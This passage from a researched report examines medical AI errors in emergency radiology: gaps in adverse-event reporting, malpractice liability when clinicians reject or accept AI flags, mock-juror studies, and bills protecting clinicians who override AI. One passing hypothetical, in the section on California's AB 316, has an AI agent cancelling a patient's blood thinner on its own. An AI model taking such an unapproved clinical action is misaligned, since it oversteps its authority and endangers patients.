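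This matters because clinicians miss some errors, and the ones they catch are the best warning of those still to come. If a bleed detector's false flags on the falx double after an update, radiologists will dismiss nearly all of them, and a few months later somebody will dismiss a real bleed in the same place. The patient's death may then lead to a report, but 200 rejected flags would have shown the change much sooner.

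More individual reports are at best a secondary answer to this, because FDA couldn't do much with 86 separate forms about false flags from every department. Hardian Health suggests that users who can't report each error should audit their tools regularly and report the results in aggregate. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to send FDA a quarterly update when they change a product's training data or the conditions in which customers use it, and to check whether similar patients get similar results. A useful quarterly report on the bleed detector would need only four numbers from each hospital: scans analysed, flags raised, flags the radiologist confirmed, and bleeds found without a flag. Radiologists' mistakes would make these numbers less accurate, but a doubling of false flags would still show up within three months.

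The existing rules contain a small precedent. FDA already lets eligible manufacturers send quarterly summaries of certain malfunctions instead of separate reports, and Ren and colleagues found that 552 of the 903 devices they studied were eligible. But those summaries cover only malfunctions that the manufacturer has already recognised as reportable, so they also leave out ordinary wrong outputs.

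### Software that is not a device

Suppose an AI tool listens to the emergency doctor's conversation with the man who fell and drafts the note, but leaves out his blood thinner, apixaban. The radiologist reads the note and treats the bright strip as less urgent. In the United States, a tool that only drafts notes is usually not a medical device, so if the man dies, Part 803 doesn't require the hospital or the supplier to report the tool to FDA. The hospital may have to report the death under state law, but that report may never reach anyone who can warn the tool's other customers.

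In Europe the gap is narrower because device law covers more kinds of decision support. The AI Act separately classifies software for sorting emergency patients as high-risk, with duties that apply from 2 December 2027. A drafting tool would often fall outside both device law and these high-risk duties.

A voluntary network now covers part of the American gap. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, has collected reports of problems with medical technology since 1972, and in 2026 it added a way to report suspected AI errors. Clinicians and hospitals can report any AI tool used in care, whether or not it is a device, and ECRI also wants reports of errors that someone caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they see a wider danger.

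For the missing blood thinner, ECRI is probably the best outside channel, because it accepts the reports that Part 803 leaves out. But reporting to it is voluntary, and it can't order a company to change a product. It also can't tell how common an error is, because it doesn't know how many notes the tool drafted correctly. Reporting to ECRI doesn't replace any report the law requires.

ECRI published a survey with the announcement. Of 124 respondents, mostly people who manage quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and its members were probably more interested in AI errors than most, so these figures are not error rates. The share who were unsure may be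 the most useful figure, because it suggests that many organisations have no way to find out whether such errors have occurred.

### The dispute over new duties

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use and received more than 100 comments. Hospitals and manufacturers disagreed about whether the existing rules are enough. MedTech Dive and RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* summarise the main positions.

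The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to add AI-specific risks to its adverse event reports, because the current categories are only malfunction, injury and death. It also wants manufacturers to monitor their products more closely the riskier they are, from occasional retesting to constant surveillance. It argues that hospitals often can't see how a model reaches its results, and that small rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor one. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do the monitoring.

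AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposes a separate system for AI. It argues that existing quality rules provide robust ways to validate designs and monitor products after sale, and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association points out that all device makers must already monitor feedback, handle complaints and control faulty products. It adds that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves after release, may need no special monitoring. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, says manufacturers already study device logs and complaints.

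The industry is right that a new form won't help if nobody fills it in. Adding "model drift" to the menu would improve the few reports that arrive, but a radiologist who rejects one flag can't know that the model has drifted. The existing duties are also broader than many hospitals realise, and the company must already review a well-written complaint.

The claim that those duties suffice is much harder to accept. The duties depend heavily on complaints, and clinicians rarely complain about errors they have corrected. If the system worked for triage software, 83 products in daily use would have produced more than two reports. RAPS also lists complaint handling and feedback among the most frequent findings in inspections under the FDA's new quality rules, so some companies do not meet their existing duties. The argument about locked models fails because a locked model's results can change when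 other equipment does. In the Royal College of Radiologists' breast screening example, the AI's recall rate tripled after an upgrade to the mammography system, although the AI had not changed.

The hospitals' position also has a gap, because a manufacturer can count flags but can't count missed bleeds unless hospitals tell it which patients had one. Manufacturers monitoring alone would therefore measure how the software behaves, but not how often it is right. A workable rule would make the manufacturer responsible for the analysis and the hospital responsible for reporting a small, fixed set of outcomes, with some help for hospitals that can't do this.

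Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care changed. Neither side emphasised these effects. Suppose doctors had believed a false flag about the man who fell, and had given him a drug to reverse his blood thinner, kept him in intensive care overnight and scanned him twice more. If he had then gone home well, an American hospital would have had no duty to report any of it.

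## Who is liable when a clinician rejects AI advice

The man who fell can sue even if nobody had a duty to report his case. If he dies, his family can sue instead. The usual claim against a doctor is negligence, and the patient has to prove four things: the doctor owed a duty of care, the doctor breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the injury did real harm. American and German law both roughly follow this outline, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026).

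### Duty, breach, causation and harm

A clinician's duty of care is seldom in dispute. A radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient this duty, even if the two never meet.

The court decides whether there was a breach by comparing the doctor's conduct with the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. A missed bleed isn't automatically a breach, because competent radiologists miss some thin bleeds. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces these tests to the cases *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997).

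Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Suppose the radiologist wrongly cleared the scan at 02:20, and a repeat scan found the bleed at 08:00. The man's lawyer has to show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the damage. If the experts agree that it would have prevented it in only 30% of such patients, the claim fails under the ordinary test, which requires a likelihood above 50%. Some American states allow compensation for the lost chance of avoiding the damage.

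A patient who was not harmed has no legal claim. If the radiologist rejects a correct AI flag for a bleed and the bleed heals by itself, the patient has no grounds to sue, but the hospital should still review the case.

In the United States, a jury of laypeople usually makes these judgments by choosing between experts hired by the two sides. In Germany, a judge decides and gives great weight to the opinion of a court-appointed expert.

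### Three outcomes for the man who fell

Suppose the bright strip was a thin bleed, and it left the man with permanent weakness on one side. The flag proves that the radiologist had a warning, but not that the radiologist was negligent, since the software also flags many normal scans. The man's lawyer will argue that a careful doctor would have looked harder. A radiologist who searched for an earlier scan, asked a colleague and arranged a repeat scan has a strong answer to that argument even though the reading was wrong, and a much stronger one than a radiologist who dismissed the flag within seconds and reported "no bleed".

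A correct rejection can also end badly. Suppose the first scan showed no bleed, the man went back on his blood thinner, and he bled three days later. The AI's false flag would then look as if it had predicted the bleed. Experts who review the first scan should find that the radiologist read it correctly, so the rejection breached no duty. The family could still claim that the doctors restarted the drug too early, but that was a separate decision. The experts should read the first scan before they learn what happened later, because hindsight makes faint findings look obvious. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them.

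Finally, suppose the flag was false and the radiologist accepted it. The doctors reversed the blood thinner, a clot formed, and the man had a stroke. The radiologist can't simply answer that the software reported a bleed, because the radiologist's job was to read the scan. If a competent colleague would have recognised thickened membrane, accepting the flag was probably a breach. The man would still have to prove that the reversal caused the stroke, since people who take blood thinners are at risk of clots anyway.

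### Can AI advice become part of the standard of care?

The best-known legal framework for these cases comes from Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, who published it in *JAMA* in 2019. They considered an AI that recommends either standard or nonstandard care, may be right or wrong, and has a doctor who either follows or rejects it. That gives eight combinations. The patient comes to harm in four of them:

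| AI advice | Doctor's response | Care the patient receives | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | Rejects it | Nonstandard | Probably |
| Standard care, but wrong | Follows it | Standard | Probably not |
| Nonstandard care, and right | Rejects it | Standard | Probably not |
| Nonstandard care, but wrong | Follows it | Nonstandard | Probably |

The last column depends only on whether the doctor gave standard care, not on the AI's advice. On this view, the safest course for a doctor is to use AI to confirm standard decisions. The AMA's *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely*, which describes a training module for doctors, similarly suggests that it may be prudent to keep to the established standard of care.

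The framework fits treatment advice better than it fits a flag on a scan. Standard care is to treat a bleed if there is one, but it may be to continue the blood thinner if there isn't. In the case of the man who fell, the table can't settle whether the radiologist read the scan with reasonable care, which is the point in dispute.

The framework could also go out of date as practice changes. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that most legal experts still consider the human professional responsible for the final decision, but that doctors may face liability for ignoring AI once it becomes part of the standard of care. A court can also raise the standard before the profession does, so following customary practice isn't always a complete defence. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent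 for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people of that age. Few courts have followed that decision.

Berz argues that a doctor should have a duty to use or rely on an AI tool only if an institution has endorsed it and the doctor has enough information to judge its output for the patient at hand. Berz doesn't consider better average accuracy enough to create that duty. The bleed detector may meet the first condition, but it does poorly on the second because it doesn't show where the bleed is. The law in Europe is also unsettled. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* notes that specialist standards for the use of AI don't yet exist there, which leaves courts with the general requirement of due care.

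A duty to respond properly to each flag, with checks like those in the model procedure given earlier, is much more plausible than a duty to obey every flag, since most flags in the example department are false. Guidelines from specialty societies could make such checks the expected practice, and English judges already rely on clinical guidelines as evidence of reasonable care. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that Price, Gerke and Cohen encouraged doctors to help shape the rules.

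### Few court decisions

There appears to be no published judgment on whether a clinician was negligent in rejecting a medical AI's output. The nearest American decision is a wrongful death case about the liability of a developer whose software screened for heart abnormalities. The case reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023, and the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

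Other disputes over medical AI have less to do with overrides. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* cites a class action against Sharp HealthCare, a Californian hospital group, as an example of problems with informing patients about AI. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* found no lawsuits over the use of the language model DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals, despite its rapid spread there.

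Claims may have been brought despite the shortage of judgments, because most malpractice cases settle out of court and the rest can take years. Newer imaging technologies have also tended to reach the courts sooner than older ones. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports Berlin's figures for Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight after CT and four after MRI.

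### How mock jurors judge a rejection

Researchers have filled part of the gap with vignettes, which are short invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the framework of Price, Gerke and Cohen on American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

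Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new groups of American and German adults in 2023, and with doctors at four German university hospitals in 2023 and 2024. The doctors stood in for the experts whom German courts appoint. The average ratings below are grouped by the dose the patient received, and a higher rating means less blame:

| Dose given | Doctor's response to the AI | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
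|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' third rating as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

In 2020 the first two rows were far apart, as were the last two, though each pair would be equal if only standard care mattered. Following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Doctors who rejected correct advice to give the standard dose were rated lowest, because they departed from both the AI and standard care.

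Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the American pattern held up, but it became much weaker. In 2023, American adults' ratings were only 0.42 points higher when the doctor followed the AI and 0.29 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. Different survey panels and a slightly different question may account for some of the decline. Both experiments also excluded many people who failed comprehension or attention checks. In 2020 this left the groups that read about a rejection smaller than the others, though Tobia and colleagues got similar results with everyone included.

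Two experiments on missed findings are closer to the case of the man who fell. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the first in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. Its 1,334 participants were English-speaking adults living in the United States, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. One group of 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about a missed lung cancer. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and those who answered "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, the person who sues. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

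| Version | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors learn that 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; jurors learn that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, support for the plaintiff was 16.6 percentage points higher when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag. Telling people that half of the software's flags were false removed the whole increase. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes (interview with Garris, *Fault Lines*, 2025). Telling people about error rates seemed to help the radiologist less in the lung cancer case. Only about 136 people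 read each version, so differences of six or seven points could easily be due to chance.

The radiologist's lawyer would therefore want to show the jury how often the flags are wrong, but the two sides may disagree about which figure applies. In the Danish hospital described earlier, 79% of flags were false. In the calculation for patients with minor trauma, about 51% were false, very close to the figure in the experiment. For major trauma, only 15% were false, which would help the plaintiff. A hospital that has measured the rate among its own patients can avoid much of this dispute.

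The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of reading matters. In its scenario, a 50-year-old patient arrives with signs of a stroke, and the radiologist has to rule out a bleed before the doctors give a drug that dissolves clots. The AI correctly flags a bleed, but the radiologist sees none, and the drug makes the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist reads it before and after seeing the flag, and misses the bleed both times.

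AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 people (about 75%) sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice. The 53% figure is close to the result without AI in the earlier experiment. The difference is large, considering that the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the same bleed both times. Participants may have been rewarding effort, or an opinion formed without the AI, but the experiment didn't test why.

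Radiologists who use triage software can seldom read a scan before seeing the AI's flag. They can still ask a second reader who doesn't know about the flag to review the scan, but nobody has tested whether jurors would judge them more favorably for doing so.

### From vignettes to real trials

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, these experiments are good evidence that a rejected flag can change how people judge the same mistake. They are much weaker evidence about how often radiologists would lose in court. Participants read a short account without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. They also read that the patient was harmed, and the instructions in the 2023 chemotherapy study ruled out any dispute over causation. Doctors win most malpractice verdicts in the United States, which is another reason not to read 73% as the chance of losing.

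Jury deliberation could make the effect larger or smaller. If 12 jurors were drawn at random from the participants in the brain bleed experiment, the chance that at least seven would side with the plaintiff before any discussion would be 56% without AI and 92% if the clinician had rejected an AI flag. If the initial majority usually wins, deliberation could therefore make the effect larger. But a good defence expert might make it smaller by persuading several jurors that most flags are false.

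The experiments may influence settlements even if few cases reach a jury. A hospital's lawyer who expects jurors to hold a rejected AI flag against the radiologist will advise paying more to settle, so the results could cost radiologists and their insurers money.

Liability may also affect how doctors practise. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Patients then bear the discomfort and anxiety of further scans and tests, and everyone shares the cost. Doctors who use language models have similar worries. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one doctor feared a lawsuit "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".

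Some extra tests are useful. In the example department, repeating the scan after each of the 88 rejected flags would mean 44 scans for every missed bleed, which may be worthwhile for patients on blood thinners. Accepting every flag to avoid blame is harder to defend, because 95 patients without a bleed could then lose the protection of their medicines or spend a night in hospital. To judge whether a repeat scan is justified, doctors can ask whether they would still order it if the software's opinion could never be used in court.

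### How fault can be shared

The radiologist is rarely the only possible defendant. A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees, though many American radiologists work for separate companies. The hospital can also be negligent itself. If it used a tool for adults on a list that included children, or ignored repeated reports of the same fault, a patient could sue over those decisions as well as the radiologist's. The comment in report 417 that this was the third such flag in a week could help prove what the hospital knew.

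The manufacturer may be liable if its product was defective. The patient could argue that the software was badly designed because it didn't show where the suspected problem was and produced so many false flags that radiologists stopped trusting it, although a correct flag that a radiologist rejected looks like evidence that the software worked. American courts don't agree on whether software counts as a product for this purpose. Federal law can block some claims about devices that passed FDA's strictest review, but it usually doesn't block design claims about devices that FDA cleared because they resemble older ones.

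Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility by percentage. Suppose the man's losses come to $1 million, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the radiologist, 25% to the manufacturer and 15% to the hospital. In some states each defendant pays only its share. In others the man can collect the whole sum from one defendant, which then has to recover the rest from the other two. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, the first rule could leave the man without its $250,000 share, while the second lets him collect that money from the radiologist or the hospital.

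A manufacturer may also argue that the radiologist's decision was a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between the manufacturer's fault and the harm. Courts usually reject this argument if the later mistake was foreseeable. A company that sells a detector whose flags radiologists must check can foresee that a tired radiologist may misjudge one. The argument is stronger if the radiologist knew the truth and did nothing, for example if the software failed to flag the bleed but the radiologist saw it and never phoned the emergency doctor. The software's failure would then have little to do with any harm that followed.

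Contracts can change who ultimately pays through an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the manufacturer, the hospital pays the manufacturer's $250,000 share in the example. Hospitals can instead ask the manufacturer to indemnify them. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from an insurance provider for health workers, advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer and the removal of disclaimers from the terms of use.

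Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. The law makes little difference if a radiologist rejects an AI's flag, since a human made that decision. It matters more if an AI agent cancels a blood thinner by itself and both the hospital and the manufacturer blame the software.

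The European Union has gone further in making manufacturers answerable. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Several provisions matter for overrides:

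- If a defect and another person's mistake together caused the harm, the manufacturer's liability to the patient isn't reduced. It may still seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital under national law.
- The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.
- It can be liable for a defect that arises from its own update, or because it failed to supply an update needed for safety.
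- If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Suppose a defective display hid the location of the bleed and the radiologist then carelessly dismissed the flag. Under the new directive, the patient could recover his full loss from the manufacturer. Under a licence like the one in the Alabama case, an American developer might pay nothing. But a patient whose doctor rejected a correct flag from a sound product has no claim under the new directive, and national law still governs the doctor's negligence. A detector that went on the market before the new directive applied stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

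### Who should carry the blame

In *Calibrating AI Reliance*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that too much of the burden falls on doctors. Hospitals expect doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors, but also to recognise when it is wrong. No one can get that balance right every time, and doctors get the blame whether they follow bad advice or reject good advice. The paper calls on hospitals to give doctors more support in deciding when to rely on AI.

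In the dermatology experiment described earlier, physicians often made the wrong choice when they and the AI disagreed, which supports the point about human ability. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a doctor doesn't have to be right every time. But the vignettes suggest that jurors may apply a stricter standard once they learn that the software found the bleed.

In most US states, health care providers are liable if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool, says Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). Anderson also sees signs of change. Utah was considering shared liability, and the company Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has obtained malpractice insurance.

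The AMA wants each party to be responsible for the part of an AI tool it controls. In October 2026 it published a liability framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, and it objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, 2026). It argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of the tool's development and deployment (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). Dividing responsibility this way is reasonable for the bleed detector because the manufacturer, the hospital and the radiologist each control a different part of how it is used.

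In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance, and wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to answer for harmful errors if they require doctors to use a particular product. It gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor can't check.

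The proposed shield is strongest in cases like that one, but it could give doctors a legal reason to accept outputs they doubt. If a doctor accepts a wrong output, the AI has arguably injured the patient and the shield may apply, whereas a doctor who rejects a correct output remains exposed to liability because the AI hasn't injured anyone. The shield also depends on whether the doctor used the tool "as intended". If the instructions require the radiologist to read the whole scan independently, a radiologist who accepts a flag without checking hasn't done so. A fairer law would protect doctors who can show they made a reasonable check before accepting or rejecting the output.

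There is also a good case for keeping clinicians answerable. The radiologist is the last person who can stop a wrong flag from leading to the wrong treatment, and people check less carefully if they face no consequences for mistakes. The radiologist may also know things about the patient that the manufacturer can't. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one panellist says that doctors who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but adds that developers must tell them exactly what the tools can and can't do. Similarly, a 2018 Japanese government notice treats AI as a tool and leaves the final diagnosis to the doctor, although *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* questions whether that is still adequate now that AI has more influence on decisions.

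Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Sharing is the better rule as long as each party is responsible for what it controls. A doctor who overrides the AI carefully but mistakenly should have a good defence, while one who never looked at the scan shouldn't be able to shift the blame to the software.

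### What medical boards want in the record

The boards that license doctors can also discipline them, even if the patient never sues, and can investigate conduct that caused no injury. Under 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American boards, doctors are responsible for how they respond to AI recommendations. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be ready to explain why, because following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from one should document the reason and be ready to defend the decision if the patient comes to harm. The guidance doesn't bind the boards, but they may well draw on it.

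The federation's advice is sound but slightly lopsided. Under it, doctors should give a written reason when they disagree with the AI, but need only be ready to explain when they agree. That makes agreeing quicker on a busy night. When the stakes are high, a hospital can correct this by requesting a brief reason in both cases, such as "bleed visible along the falx on slices 14 to 17".

The record also matters in court. Berz explains that an English court may infer negligence when a doctor departs from an established protocol without explanation, and that a court may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information within its control. Under Germany's civil code, if the record omits a medically necessary step that the doctor should have documented, the court presumes that the doctor didn't take it.

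In the case of the man who fell, "disagree with AI" would be a poor entry because it gives no evidence that the radiologist examined the strip. The earlier sample note is much more useful, partly because the radiologist wrote it before the repeat scan. If the radiologist recorded the reason only after the 08:00 scan showed a bleed, the man's lawyer would suggest that the radiologist had invented it.

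## Protecting clinicians who override or report

The chart note that could help the radiologist in court also lets the hospital's managers see who rejected the software's flag. Even when a hospital allows every clinician to override its software, clinicians may not do so if they think they could lose a shift, a promotion or their job for it.

### Why clinicians may not use the power to override

The most obvious reason is fear of discipline. Liz Ortega, a member of California's State Assembly, told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that nurses and other health workers had described a "double bind". Their bosses expected them to follow the AI's output, and they risked retaliation if they overrode it, but they got the blame if they followed it and it was wrong.

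The published evidence consists mostly of individual accounts like these. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes Susan, an invented nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She spends a week unable to find anyone who can override the scheduling software, and ends up working a night shift she had asked not to work. Her story can't show how many hospitals work this way, and it concerns shifts, not treatment. Capitol Weekly also interviewed an emergency doctor at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, who often wants to delete much of what an AI tool suggests about diagnosis and treatment. The doctor asked for anonymity because of Kaiser's media policies, so the request isn't evidence that Kaiser punishes overrides. No survey seems to have measured how often fear of their employer leads nurses or doctors to accept an output they doubt.

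Productivity targets can discourage careful overrides even if nobody threatens the clinician. Suppose a radiologist normally reads 20 head scans an hour but spends ten extra minutes on each rejected flag, looking for an earlier scan, phoning the emergency doctor and writing a note. With 88 rejections per 1,000 scans, as in the example department, the radiologist averages between 15 and 16 scans an hour. A colleague who dismisses every false flag in seconds looks about 30% faster. When the AI drafts a note, signing it is the quickest choice, so the same target leads to careless acceptance.

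Comparing clinicians with their colleagues also changes what they do. At Penda Health, such comparisons were among the changes that reduced the number of unresolved red alerts, which probably helped patients because most of the alerts were sound. But in the example department, 68% of the bleed detector's flags are wrong, so ranking radiologists by how often they agreed with it would reward mistakes. Automated ratings of staff can also measure the wrong thing. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' phone calls at Kaiser, has struggled with technology that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse.

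Clinicians may also worry about who will read the override log. A patient's lawyer who obtained it could tell a jury that a radiologist had rejected the software's warnings 88 times in 1,000 scans. The hospital could answer that 86 of those rejections were right, but only if it had followed up the patients.

### The Right to Override Act

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), S. 2997, would make some of these pressures illegal. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate committee for health and labor the same day. LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), listed three sponsors, all Democrats, and no further action by the end of August 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

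The U.S. Senate bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the software's output, and override data as any data about whether people followed or departed from outputs, including metadata and audit logs. The bill covers software based on clinical guidelines as well as software that learned from data, so it would apply to both an older drug-warning system and a new sepsis score. It would protect employees, doctors with admitting privileges, and the professionals who decide for health insurers whether to approve a treatment.

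An employer that uses such software would have to let professionals override it "in a timely manner" if they judge that doing so is right for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Making a nurse find a supervisor three floors away would be hard to defend under that wording. The employer would also have to train staff in when and how to override, and take feedback from them and their representatives, including on outputs that need frequent overrides. A committee would meet at least every three months, with at least as many non-managers as managers and with union members where staff have a union. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions but wouldn't have to adopt them.

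The bill bans "adverse employment action" against a professional because of an override. Its definition includes a harder schedule, a poor appraisal, lost training or a retaliatory investigation. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, and up to ten times as much for repeat violations. The worker could also sue in federal court for lost pay and for statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000.

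A separate clause protects people who go to their employer, a government body or a workers' representative to complain about a violation or seek help with an AI problem. Statutory damages under this clause range from $10,000 to $100,000. The clause probably covers report 417, which went to the hospital's safety team, and would cover a report to the FDA. It doesn't clearly cover a complaint sent directly to the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer is often best able to fix the fault.

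None of this would protect a clinician from a malpractice claim. The bill expressly preserves those claims for care that a professional provides by overriding an output.

The part on override data is less well designed. The employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing override data about a specific professional, or about a group if people could reasonably work out who is in it. The ban would have exceptions for telling a patient about a decision in their care, and for civil, criminal or administrative actions that involve malpractice, negligence or a breach of any law. The employer could still review how well the AI performs.

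The bill doesn't define "sharing", so the term may cover a safety officer showing one radiologist's rejected scans to another radiologist for checking. The exception for certain legal actions probably doesn't cover ordinary peer review, in which colleagues assess a clinician's work. On that reading, a plaintiff's lawyer could receive the radiologist's overrides by name, but a colleague who could correct a bad habit couldn't see them. An exception for confidential review by colleagues would solve this.

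Removing names doesn't always keep people anonymous. If only one radiologist works at night, anyone with the rota can identify the person who saw a flag at 02:12. The technical extract for the manufacturer should therefore give the minutes between stages, not the clock times.

### What AB 2575 would have changed in California

Ortega's own bill, AB 2575, got much further. The California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. Carmen Comsti of the nurses' association told Capitol Weekly that nurses have a duty to speak up for patients, including by warning doctors and the hospital about anything they think would not benefit the patient. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's president, Sandy Reding, argued that nurses catch errors every day before they reach the bedside, and that hospitals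 now want machines to overrule them. Some supporters wanted more protection than the bill as passed provides. An analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) quotes an argument that workers should not "be held liable for any AI errors" when they use their judgment to follow or override an AI.

The legislature removed two disclosure requirements before it passed the bill. The April version would have required hospitals to tell users in writing that they may override an output (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575*, 2026). By June, the legislature had replaced this notice with a provision letting staff ask for a list of the hospital's tools and for facts about each one (LegiScan, *AB 2575*, 2026). The final text contains neither the notice nor the list (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026).

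It kept the protection from retaliation. An employer could not punish a worker who provides direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's override of an output or reliance on it. Covering reliance improves on the Senate bill, which bans adverse employment action only for overrides and so gives staff a slight legal reason to override. But because of the word "solely", the protection might not apply if a manager disciplined a nurse for both an override and late charting.

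Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow the employer's written policies, except any policy of accepting the software's output or not overriding it. A worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, ordered temporary relief and issued a citation.

The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition that included physicians' groups, warned of "unrestrained authority" to override without review. It also argued that a hospital could face liability for using peer review or discipline to address a clinician's error. David Simon, the association's spokesman, told Capitol Weekly that clinicians whose overrides harmed patients would be "insulated from remedial actions". Ortega replied that nurses and other providers must still follow the standard of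 care.

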